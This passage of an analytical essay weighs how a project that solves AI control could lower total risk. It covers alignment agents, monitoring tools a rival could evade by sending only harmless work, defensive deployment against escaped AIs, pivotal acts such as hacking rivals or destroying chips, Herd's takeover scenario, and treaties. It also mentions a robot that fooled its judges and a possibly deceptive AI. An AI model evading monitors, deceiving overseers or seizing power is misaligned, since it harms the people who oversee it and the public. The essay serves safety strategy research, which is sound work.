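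Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. For a benchmark *b* with a maximum score of 1,

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

so a model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is only 0.40, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

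The agents improved the models on all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

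That comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues prefer to see the result as a division of labour, in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

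Each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, plus the cost of the chips on which they train the model. Anthropic has released the software that organises the agents so that others can use it to align their own models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already made similar software available, with an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

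But the agents need a score they can try to raise, and the worst failures may not have one. Nobody has a benchmark for a fault that has not yet appeared, or one so rare that it shows up only after days of work. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, which a commercial developer would probably do. So the study supports lending AI labour to fix known, measurable faults, but gives much less reason to think that such labour could find and remove a hidden tendency to seek power.

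Most of the experiments also had a strong AI repairing weak ones, but a rival at the frontier would need help with a model as capable as the helper. In one trial closer to that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was judged by the same kind of audit it had been trying to improve on.

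### What the rival has to let in

The tools differ in how much access they need. Petri can test a model by conversing with it, although more realistic tests need the instructions and software that the developer uses with the model. A guardrail has to be able to intercept everything the AI does, including its work inside the company, where a new model may be most dangerous. Research agents have to retrain the model, so they need its weights. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used models that anyone can download, but a frontier company's weights are among its most valuable secrets.

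The rival could let the safe project's AI see its code and training data, but this would expose its secrets to a competitor. Alternatively, the safe project could let the rival run a copy of the safe AI on the rival's own computers, but that would mean handing over the AI's weights. An independent body could instead host both companies' systems and report only the results. Projects could also agree to let their AIs inspect one another for signs of danger and pass on nothing else. The projects would have to trust the host or the inspecting AI, which should be easier if the safe project can prove that its AI does only what it is told.

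A rival can also switch the tools off. The supplier may notice if the rival stops using a monitoring service, but not if the rival sends it only the harmless part of an AI's work. The rival is most tempted to evade a tool that blocks something valuable, such as an experiment that might put it ahead. Tools that a rival installs voluntarily therefore protect much better against its mistakes than against risks it takes deliberately to get ahead.

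Some of this help could speed the rival up. A method for raising safety scores by repeated trial and error can raise capability scores too, and Chen and colleagues note that feedback on capability is easier to obtain. The software adds little to this risk, since AI companies already know how to optimise for a benchmark, but the AI that does the work matters more. If the rival's own AI is nearly as good, borrowing the safe project's AI will add little to the rival's progress on either capability or safety. A company further behind has more to gain on both. The safe project could supply a service that does only safety work, with a monitor to enforce the limit. However, Pachocki's observation that progress on safety and capability is intertwined suggests that the limit would be hard to define.

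### Renting a safe AI instead of building one

Perhaps fewer companies would build powerful AI if they could rent a safe one cheaply. Most businesses want an AI to write software, answer customers or design drugs, and don't care who trained it. On this view, it is more practical to make sure that somebody sells a safe and useful AI than to stop everyone from building an unsafe one. The safe project would need no access to its competitors' systems and would be paid for providing the AI.

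In the five-project calculation, suppose the safe project persuades two of the other four to rent its AI and stop building their own, while the other two continue at 10% risk each. The total risk falls to 19%, compared with 22% if the same two keep building and adopt the safe method. Renting lowers the risk slightly more because the two projects add no risk once they stop building. Low prices might also make investors less willing to fund new projects, which would have to compete with a cheap product that already works.

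The companies that accept this offer will mostly be those that see AI as a means to something else. A developer that wants to lead the field cannot do so by renting the leader's AI. Karnofsky thinks some developers would welcome a cautious competitor's exit, and those developers are unlikely to leave the race themselves because that competitor offers good prices. Governments may not want their armed forces or economies to depend on an AI that a foreign company can withdraw. Renting would therefore reduce the number of less ambitious projects but leave the ones that worry people most.

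The risk of misuse also limits which customers the supplier can accept, because a safe AI would work as reliably for a harmful customer as for any other. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, because it did not yet have safeguards that would prevent serious misuse. Customers who cannot rent the strongest model have a reason to look for a less scrupulous supplier or build their own.

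### Defending everyone else

Defensive deployment means using a safe AI to make the world harder for dangerous AIs to harm, and it requires nothing from the rival. A safe AI can find and repair the software flaws that a dangerous AI would exploit, and it can help governments look for dangerous projects. Safe AIs could also hinder a dangerous one just by being common. An AI that escapes its developer may need money and human helpers, and these will be harder to get if equally capable and more trustworthy AIs already do the work it could offer. Karnofsky relies on this kind of defence in his answer to Wiblin.

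Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a large real example. It gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Its launch partners in April included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Google, which builds competing models, was also a partner, so competition evidently did not stop it from accepting help with its software, though letting Anthropic inspect its AI would be a much bigger step.

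By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in them as serious. Experts, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

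The last figure was bound to rise, because many of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of a product called Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model already generally available.

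Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it moved the members into a wider scheme with three levels of access. It expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, so the defenders' head start was useful only for the repairs they could finish before then. Solving the control problem would speed up these repairs, since people could let a reliable AI write, test and install them with much less supervision. Other dangers can't be fixed as quickly. Even if an AI designed a vaccine against a new virus in an hour, the vaccine would still have to be made and distributed.

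### Can good AIs stop bad ones?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that defence of this kind would be enough. In *What Does It Take to Defend the World against Out-of-Control AGIs?* (2022), he considers a world where some people have powerful AIs under control and others let theirs escape. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and an AI that doesn't care about human survival can use methods that no defender would. For instance, it might start a nuclear war with existing weapons. The people with controlled AIs want to obey the law and avoid wars, and they may not trust their AIs enough to let them act quickly on their own. The controlled AIs could therefore lose even if they were as capable as the escaped ones.

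*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) examines the legal part of this argument more closely. A private company running the defensive AI can protect its clients' computers but may have few legal options elsewhere. A police AI can do more, but only within its own country and only after someone breaks the law, so it could not stop an AI that gained power through legal persuasion and business deals. An army or a secret service could act abroad, but would risk starting a war. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers, but those powers might threaten the public.

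Barten and Martin also explain why several layers of defence may not be enough. If a dangerous AI has to get past three independent layers, each of which fails 20% of the time, it succeeds in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attempts. But suppose there are five separate areas, such as computer security and biology, and the AI can take over by winning in any one of them. If the defence in each area holds with a probability of 95%, all five hold with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves the AI a 23% chance of taking over. These figures are only illustrations, and Barten and Martin conclude that the real balance between attack and defence is uncertain.

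Defenders have advantages too. They can raise money openly, work with the authorities and ask the public for help, while an escaped AI has to hide or deceive people. If defenders also have most of the resources, Karnofsky's comparison with police and criminals applies. The balance between attack and defence probably varies by field, and biology may favour the attacker much more than computer security does. A world that has had years to prepare is also a harder target, so Byrnes's argument is most convincing for an attack that comes before safe AIs have had time to strengthen defences.

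There is also a tension in the view that whoever attacks first will win, because the safe project could then presumably strike first to stop the dangerous projects, which would be a pivotal act. Pessimists can answer that such an act might be possible but so bloody, or so likely to start a nuclear war, that decent people would put it off until it was too late.

How long a defence must last matters as much as its strength. In a comment on Barten and Martin, Seth Herd argues that their measures could work against AIs of roughly human ability, but not against one that can invent strategies at a truly superhuman level. He expects the measures to improve safety for months to years, which he thinks might still be crucial. In the long run, he thinks the only viable strategies are probably stopping such AIs from spreading or having someone benevolent take over.

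## Binding or stopping the projects that will not adopt

Methods, tools and rented AIs help only the developers that want them. In the five-project calculation, three adopters at 2% risk and one hold-out at 10% leave a total risk of 15%. If the safe project improves its method until each adopter's risk is only 1%, the total falls to 13%. If somebody stops the hold-out instead, it falls to 6%. Once most developers have adopted the method, helping them further lowers the total risk less than constraining the one that refused.

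Some developers may refuse to adopt safety measures even if the safety tax is low. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that the situation would still look nerve-wracking if safe AI took only about 10% more effort than dangerous AI, because so many developers might try to skip the extra effort. He hoped that cautious companies and governments could together "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Defensive deployment aims to prevent the catastrophe after dangerous systems are deployed. Stopping developers from deploying them requires constraining people who don't consent, through measures that range from a clause in a sales contract to an attack on a data centre.

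### Conditions on customers, suppliers and partners

The mildest constraints do not require government action. The safe project decides who may use its AI, so it could sell its best model only to companies that buy no AI from developers who have failed an independent audit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hold-out earns $4 billion a year from customers who also want the safe project's AI. If the condition costs the hold-out half of that revenue, or $2 billion a year, paying a safety tax of $1 billion would be cheaper. The plan works only if those customers would rather lose the hold-out's AI than the safe project's. Otherwise, the safe project loses their revenue.

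Suppliers could impose conditions too. Frontier developers need advanced chips, which few companies can make, and many developers rent data centres. If the safe project is a large customer of a cloud company, it could ask the company to demand an audit from anyone who trains a very large model on its machines. The cloud company would bear most of the cost, because it might lose the hold-out's business, so it would probably agree only if the safe project's business was worth more. Some cloud companies also build their own AI, and a hold-out that owns its data centres can ignore the condition until it needs new chips.

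The safe project could also pay a rival to cooperate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists, as one remedy for racing, a promise by developers to broadly distribute any profits above 1% of world GDP. On a smaller scale, the safe project could give a rival a share of its future profits if the rival adopts the safe method or stops building. The safe project's investors would pay for this, and the offer would appeal most to rivals that already expect to lose.

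All these conditions make the safe project a judge of its competitors, and it profits whenever it finds them unsafe, so an independent auditor would be more credible. Several developers acting together would have more power over a project that refuses to adopt than a single developer would, but they might break competition law. Commercial conditions also have little effect on a project that a government funds and supplies.

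### From company policy to law

Karnofsky described in 2022 how voluntary restraint might become compulsory. People would first develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI might be dangerous. The leading companies would then commit not to build or deploy an AI that failed the tests, and this would be hard to evade even if some of their staff wanted to. Potential employees and investors would put soft pressure on newer companies to make the same commitment. Eventually governments would write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.

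Enforcing those treaties could involve considerable force. Karnofsky noted that the United States monitors other countries for signs of nuclear weapons work without their permission, and that it might respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or even military strikes. He suggested that it could take a similar approach to AI projects that use huge amounts of computing and volunteer no information about their safety practices. Companies bear most of the cost of the early steps, and taxpayers pay for the monitoring. If a strike leads to a war, the people who live through it suffer far more.

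Laws on new technology also tend to be either late or badly aimed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but not exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He thinks a law written then had a high risk of being ineffective.

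A solution to the control problem would remove part of this difficulty, because hold-outs could no longer object that nobody knows how to meet the standard. But a law that prescribed the safe project's own method might force developers to use it on models it doesn't suit. Lawmakers could instead demand evidence of a safe result, which would leave developers free to use other methods but would require a regulator who can judge the evidence. The rules would also need to cover more than the companies that say they are building superintelligence. Otherwise they would bind the developers most likely to have safety teams and miss a sceptic who builds the same thing but calls it a software tool.

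### What the law requires now

The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, examine a model, order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act applies to models that developers put on the European market, and it exempts military and national security uses, so it does little to bind a hold-out that works for an army or sells nothing in Europe.

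The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have passed their own. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Large developers will have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since the Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, even the higher fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. Illinois also has a law for frontier developers, SB 315. State laws can embarrass a hold-out by making its practices more visible, but they cannot bind a laboratory in another country.

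In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a hold-out can decline to sign it, or sign it and do nothing. A developer could comply with the accord and all of these laws without knowing whether it could control its AI. The rules require companies to look for dangers and disclose them, which is easier than proving that an AI is safe.

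### Dewey's four ways to end the risk

Regulation may lower the risk in each year without ever ending it. If the total risk of catastrophe is 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one is 60% over ten years (0.95¹⁰) and 36% over twenty. Regulation that halves the annual risk raises the chance over twenty years to 60%, the same as over ten years without regulation.

For this reason, a strategy that ends the risk may be worthwhile even if it is itself dangerous. If it carries a one-off risk *q*, and the alternative is to live with an annual risk *r* for *n* years, the strategy improves the chance of survival whenever

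1 − *q* > (1 − *r*)^*n*.

With an annual risk *r* of 5% over *n* = 20 years, *q* could be as high as 64%. This explains why some people contemplate drastic acts. But we should be wary of such acts, because the people considering them have to estimate *r* and *n* themselves and could easily exaggerate the danger from their rivals.

Dewey finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk: international coordination, a sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage. He argues that any effective strategy has to work even if governments nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects. A private company's plan is therefore inadequate if it fails once the state takes over the company.

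International coordination requires the least power and the most openness from the safe project. Governments would agree to forbid dangerous projects or to run one project together. The safe project would contribute tools for checking on other projects and evidence that its own solution works, and it would have to obey the same rules as everyone else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* considers merging all development of transformative AI into a single global project and warns that this might replace the danger of competition with the danger of concentrated power. It also doubts that countries can credibly promise to give up a military advantage when their adversaries might break the agreement.

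A sovereign AI would act on its own judgement, without waiting for instructions, and would prevent dangerous AIs from arising. The safe project's solution to the control problem can make an AI do what the project intends, but a sovereign AI also needs good values of its own, because nobody may be able to correct it later. The project would have to decide whose values those should be and find a way to instil them.

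In an AI-empowered project, people keep making the decisions and use their AI to gain enough power to stop everyone else. The safe project's solution to the control problem fits this strategy best, if it still works on an AI strong enough for the task. The project also needs a large lead. Everyone else must rely on the good intentions of whoever runs the project, which may be a government by then.

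Finally, a project might gain a decisive advantage from some technology other than AI, perhaps a new kind of manufacturing or surveillance. This would not in principle require solving the control problem, but the safe project would probably use its AI to invent the technology, so the strategy would have much the same requirements as an AI-empowered project.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, include a possibility that has no counterpart among Dewey's four, a balance in which many AIs police one another, which is closer to defensive deployment. In his 2014 slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, a year before he set out those four, Dewey called planning and enacting a complete solution "probably too hard" for lack of information, and proposed improving safety knowledge and coordination step by step.

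### The pivotal act

A pivotal act would be the quickest and most forceful way for an AI-empowered project to end the risk. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several versions in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). A project might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, run automated media campaigns to get them shut down by legal means, or demonstrate a powerful threat and tell them to stop "or else". Such an act would harm the competitors immediately and expose everyone else to the risk that it fails or starts a war.

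Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the first group to build a safe, very capable AI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. They reason that an unsafe AI of this kind could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects will probably build one if allowed to continue. Critch accepts the danger and agrees that somebody has to deal with the other projects, but he denies that the first group has to do it. Before a company has an AI that powerful, it will probably have weaker ones with surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible, and the outsiders can help bring about regulation.

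He also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These employees will have trouble working with other institutions, and as the company grows they will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. The competitors, who may hear about the plan from former employees, will fear for their own safety and race harder.

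We can add this effect to the earlier calculation. Suppose a project prepares for three years and then carries out an act with a one-off risk of 20%. If the annual risk stays at 5% during the preparation, the chance of surviving both is 0.95³ × 0.8, or 69%. If fear of the project raises the annual risk to 10%, the chance falls to 58%. Waiting ten years at 5% a year for governments to end the risk peacefully gives a slightly better chance, 60%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an act that looks attractive by itself can be a bad plan once we count the years of preparation.

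Critch warns that the AI carrying out the act could be deceptive or have the wrong aims. This objection does not apply to the safe project, which has by assumption solved the control problem. His other objections concern people, and they still apply. Solving the control problem might even make the staff more tempted to act, because they could no longer cite distrust of their own AI as a reason to hold back.

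Critch thinks humanity should have a way to shut down an AI that has leaked onto the internet, or a country's reckless project, without using explosives. He does not object to the hardware-destroying weapons themselves, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan this. A commenter on his post replied that people who favour pivotal acts mostly imagine a world where other institutions aren't worried about AI, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". These advocates have considered persuading governments, but are much more pessimistic about it than Critch is.

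In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that many companies and states could bring about a decisive change together. He imagines an "AI immune system" with far better computer security and a network of devices that would disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Various companies and governments could build and install its parts gradually, and no one would have to change the whole world at once.

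The sequel also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who thinks no mild pivotal act exists. He argues that an AI weak enough to be harmless is too weak to prevent others from building a dangerous one. His example of an act that would work is to "burn all GPUs", which are the chips developers use to train and run AI. In the comments, he objects that Critch's plan sounds less frightening only because it is vaguer. He asks who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

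Critch's plan has the advantage of not making one company the enemy of all the others, but Yudkowsky is right that it needs coercion too. Another commenter pointed out that a false alarm might lead the immune system to fire a weapon at equipment in another country. Yudkowsky's claim about weak AIs matters less to the safe project than to other developers, because the safe project can keep its AI safe without keeping it weak. It could therefore attempt a strong pivotal act if it decided that it should.

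### Seth Herd's argument

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that solving alignment could still lead to disaster, though many people assume it would make humanity safe. His argument has four premises.

Herd first claims that a solution will probably produce AIs that follow orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. He also expects an AI that follows instructions to be easier to build than one with good values, and easier to correct if something goes wrong. Some commenters disagree. One thinks good values are a fairly easy target, and points out that leading companies already train their models to resist malicious use. But another notes that anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove those values, which would leave an AI that obeys its new owner.

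Herd's second premise is that nobody will perform a pivotal act early on. If AI improves gradually, the first very capable systems won't be able to do anything as dramatic as destroying the world's chips with tiny machines. They would have to hack into existing projects and monitor the world for new ones. That could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge may lack the nerve to try it. A commenter adds that such an act would be illegal and that AI companies generally obey the law. Governments seem more likely to attempt one, but he notes that the United States did not stop the Soviet atomic project before it produced a bomb.

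The third premise follows if the second is true. More and more people will have an AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning it can make itself more intelligent and then use that intelligence to improve itself further.

The fourth premise is that one of these people will eventually strike first. That person could tell their AI to hide, build factories and robots, improve itself, and develop new weapons until it was sure to win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a repeated game, a player who attacks can expect retaliation, but here the losers may not survive to retaliate. Each player might prefer peace and still attack for fear that another will attack first.

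The chance of an attack rises with the number of players. If each has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.99^*N* for *N* players, or about 9% with nine players and 63% with a hundred. Herd acknowledges that the world has so far survived nuclear weapons, but with only nine countries holding them. He thinks humanity could also survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments. A commenter suggests that the holders could agree to share the enormous wealth their AIs produce, which would weaken the motive to attack. Herd thinks this could work for a small group that also kept anyone else from joining. But if the technology keeps spreading, it will reach teenagers and others whose motives are less rational.

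Another commenter raises the tension mentioned earlier, here between the fourth premise and the second. The commenter argues that if the first attack would win, a pivotal act was feasible, and that an attacker who can't prevent others from building new AIs hasn't really won.

Herd agrees that the same abilities make both possible, but he uses "pivotal act" to mean one done for good ends, and decent people may hold back from it. Someone more selfish would find it easier to order an AI to hide and build an army, or to provoke a nuclear war that improved their own chances. So he fears that the worst person with such an AI will act first.

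This answer saves the argument, but it makes the outcome depend on the character of a few people. Herd changed his mind about the second premise after the discussion. He now thinks the danger is so obvious that the first groups to control such AIs will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if the act is risky. He hopes they will do it as gently as possible, by declaring a global moratorium, sharing the benefits of their AI widely to win over other governments, and using the AI to maintain the moratorium with little force. They could then work on giving an AI good values.

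His argument also depends on how easily an AI can hide while it prepares. If governments can watch every large concentration of chips, a secret project has less chance of growing strong enough to win, and the third and fourth premises both become less likely.

### MIRI's case for an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants to build that kind of oversight before anyone has a superintelligent AI. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of its governance research rejects relying on one project to save everybody. It recommends an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere), and then a long halt to frontier development. Countries could build the off switch without first agreeing that a halt is necessary.

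MIRI considers three alternatives and finds them all too dangerous. In the first, the United States races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide. MIRI objects that the country would be racing before anyone knew how to steer such an AI, and that other powers might resort to war or sabotage to prevent it. Solving the control problem would address the objection about steering but not the risk of war. In the second, governments leave the companies mostly alone, which MIRI thinks would do nothing about loss of control. In the third, countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They would have to detect each dangerous project in time, and the sabotage could lead to war.

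*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sets out the halt in detail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually includes almost every country. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would pressure reluctant countries, with sanctions if necessary.

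The agreement bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so nobody could legally train another like it, although people could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips, running at about half their maximum speed, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At that rate, they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A small secret cluster could therefore break the rules, but it would have trouble training a frontier model.

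That margin shrinks as researchers find ways to train the same AI with less computation. If they halved the amount needed every year, in five years a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would be as effective as one of 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. The research ban may be the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher with a good idea is much harder to find than a warehouse full of chips.

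The chips may be hard to control too. A commenter on Herd's post suggests building them to stop working unless they receive regular certificates from the treaty's authorities. Herd says he would be shocked if that could stop a technically skilled government that had the chips from using them. Scher and colleagues want to develop such tamper-resistant controls, but they would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access.

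They acknowledge that under the agreement everyone would forgo some benefits of more advanced AI, industry and financial markets would bear losses, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

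Distrust could prevent an agreement even if both sides wanted one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when self-interest would lead countries to pause. In one of its four scenarios, which it calls Trust, both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will keep racing while it pauses. With invented values for one country, the choice might look like this:

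| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 7 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*). It should pause if *p* is above 40%. Suppose inspections would reveal cheating early enough for the country to resume its own work, so that pausing while its rival races is worth 1.5 instead of 0. It should then pause if *p* is above 14%. Inspections can therefore make an agreement possible between countries that hardly trust each other.

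A solution to the control problem could upset this. Racing alone is worth only 7 because the country fears losing control of its own AI. If one of its companies has removed that danger, racing alone might be worth 12. The country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even with the inspections. It would still like the rival to pause, but the rival has no reason to sign an agreement it expects the other side to break. To get the rival to sign, the country might have to place its own project under the same inspections and share what the project produces.

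## How shared safety could leave total risk unchanged or raise it

A country that no longer fears losing control of its own AI gains more from racing, and something similar could be true of every company that adopts the safe project's method. Once its AI is safer, a company can train the next one sooner, release it more widely and spend less on monitoring it. Investors who stayed away because of the danger may fund new projects. A dictator who could not trust a powerful AI to obey him can start to use one. Governments may decide they no longer need to regulate AI.

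Sceptics who make this argument can accept that the method works. They expect people to respond with risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step safer, as when drivers with better brakes follow the car ahead more closely. If developers respond by moving faster, the total risk could return to where it started or go higher, even though each AI is safer than it would have been at the old speed.

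### Four ways alignment work can backfire

Guest and colleagues describe four problems for governments, charities and others who fund alignment work in the public interest. They define alignment as the extent to which an AI acts as its developer intended, so their warnings apply directly to the safe project's solution.

Guest and colleagues worry most that alignment work will advance capability more than safeguards. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, so customers may pay OpenAI more for it, and OpenAI can spend the money on training a more capable successor. Alignment research can also give capability researchers ideas, although Guest and colleagues suspect that this matters little, since many people already work on capability directly. They recommend that funders favour work that reduces large risks more than it improves products, and that outside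 experts look for flaws in each project's claims. Researchers could also share findings that could advance both safeguards and capability only with people who build safeguards, but then fewer people could check the findings or build on them.

An AI can also look safer than it is, which gives people a false sense of security. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Even a method that works on today's AI can mislead people if it fails on a stronger one. Guest and colleagues say that Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to make its Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, behave less badly. They think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the episode alerted people to alignment problems without doing much harm. They want outside auditors to examine high-risk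 systems, researchers to say whether a technique will still work on more capable AI, and developers to keep the ability to withdraw a model after release. These precautions would matter a great deal for a project adopting the safe project's method, because it might install only the easier part and believe it had the whole.

The third problem is a "dangerous valley", where an AI is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Let *p* be the chance that releasing the AI causes a catastrophe. A self-interested developer releases it if

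*p* < (developer's gain) / (developer's loss in a catastrophe),

while society would want it released only if

*p* < (society's gain) / (society's loss in a catastrophe).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer stands to gain $20 billion and lose $100 billion, so it releases the AI if the risk *p* is below 20%. Society as a whole stands to gain $60 billion and lose $10 trillion, so it would want the AI released only if *p* is below 0.6%. At a 30% risk, the developer keeps the AI in the laboratory. If a shared method then cuts the risk to 10%, the developer releases it and exposes the public to a new danger. If a better method cut the risk to 0.5%, society would also want the AI released.

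The valley is a problem only if fear of catastrophe was holding the developer back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objects that AI labs and the rest of society seem to disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. A developer that wrongly estimates its risk at 0.1% would have released its AI even with a true risk of 30%, so a method that cuts the true risk to 10% helps. Risk compensation is therefore most likely among developers who understand the danger. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, agreements to redistribute very large profits, and limits on how many developers can decide alone to release an AI.

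Finally, if a developer intends harm, an AI that does what the developer intends is more dangerous than one that doesn't. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, the principal being whoever the AI serves. A totalitarian government could use aligned AI for mass surveillance with less fear that the AI would cause an accident. Herd's argument that obedient AIs will end up in the hands of someone who attacks first is an extreme version of this problem. To reduce this risk, governments can keep large clusters of chips from malicious developers and punish misuse, and companies can guard their models' weights. If the developer means well, however, alignment reduces misuse, because the AI refuses harmful customers more reliably.

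Guest and colleagues call alignment work "extremely valuable" and do not conclude that people should do less of it. They expect that funders can limit all four problems enough to make it highly beneficial. But many of their remedies require a government to license developers, control chips or punish misuse. A safe project can publish its method without these measures, though it would then rely on others to deal with the side effects.

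### Openness and a shorter lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers what happens if developers promptly release their code and scientific findings. Developers would then differ only in computing power and data, so he expects more of them to reach the final stage close together. A less careful team would overtake a leader that paused for six months to build and test a control method, or that adopted one that weakened its AI. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a project with a long lead could use it and stay ahead.

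Even after one project solves the control problem, projects that adopt its method may need months to fit it to their own systems. A company two weeks ahead of its nearest rival would lose its lead by taking that time.

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay responding to the founding of OpenAI, illustrates the danger with two invented scientists. Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligent AI but wants to test it before switching it on. If he publishes his design, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the AI on immediately. The most careless person with enough computers therefore determines how soon the AI starts running.

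However, Bostrom makes an exception for safety techniques, where he thinks openness "seems unambiguously good" provided it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Outsiders can correct a developer's optimism about its own safety, which is easier to sustain than optimism about capability because capability gets tested more often. He adds that developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety.

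Bostrom's argument supports publishing the safety method if the safe project can separate it from the rest of its work. If the two are inseparable, publication shortens the project's lead, but Dr. Amoral cannot take the capability without the safety. The worst release would let a careless reader learn the profitable capabilities and skip the safety method.

Bostrom thinks openness does less harm while very advanced AI is still far off, because the information would spread anyway before the final stage. But a project that has solved the control problem for very capable AI would probably publish its solution late in development, when even a week's lead matters.

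### If only careful companies adopt

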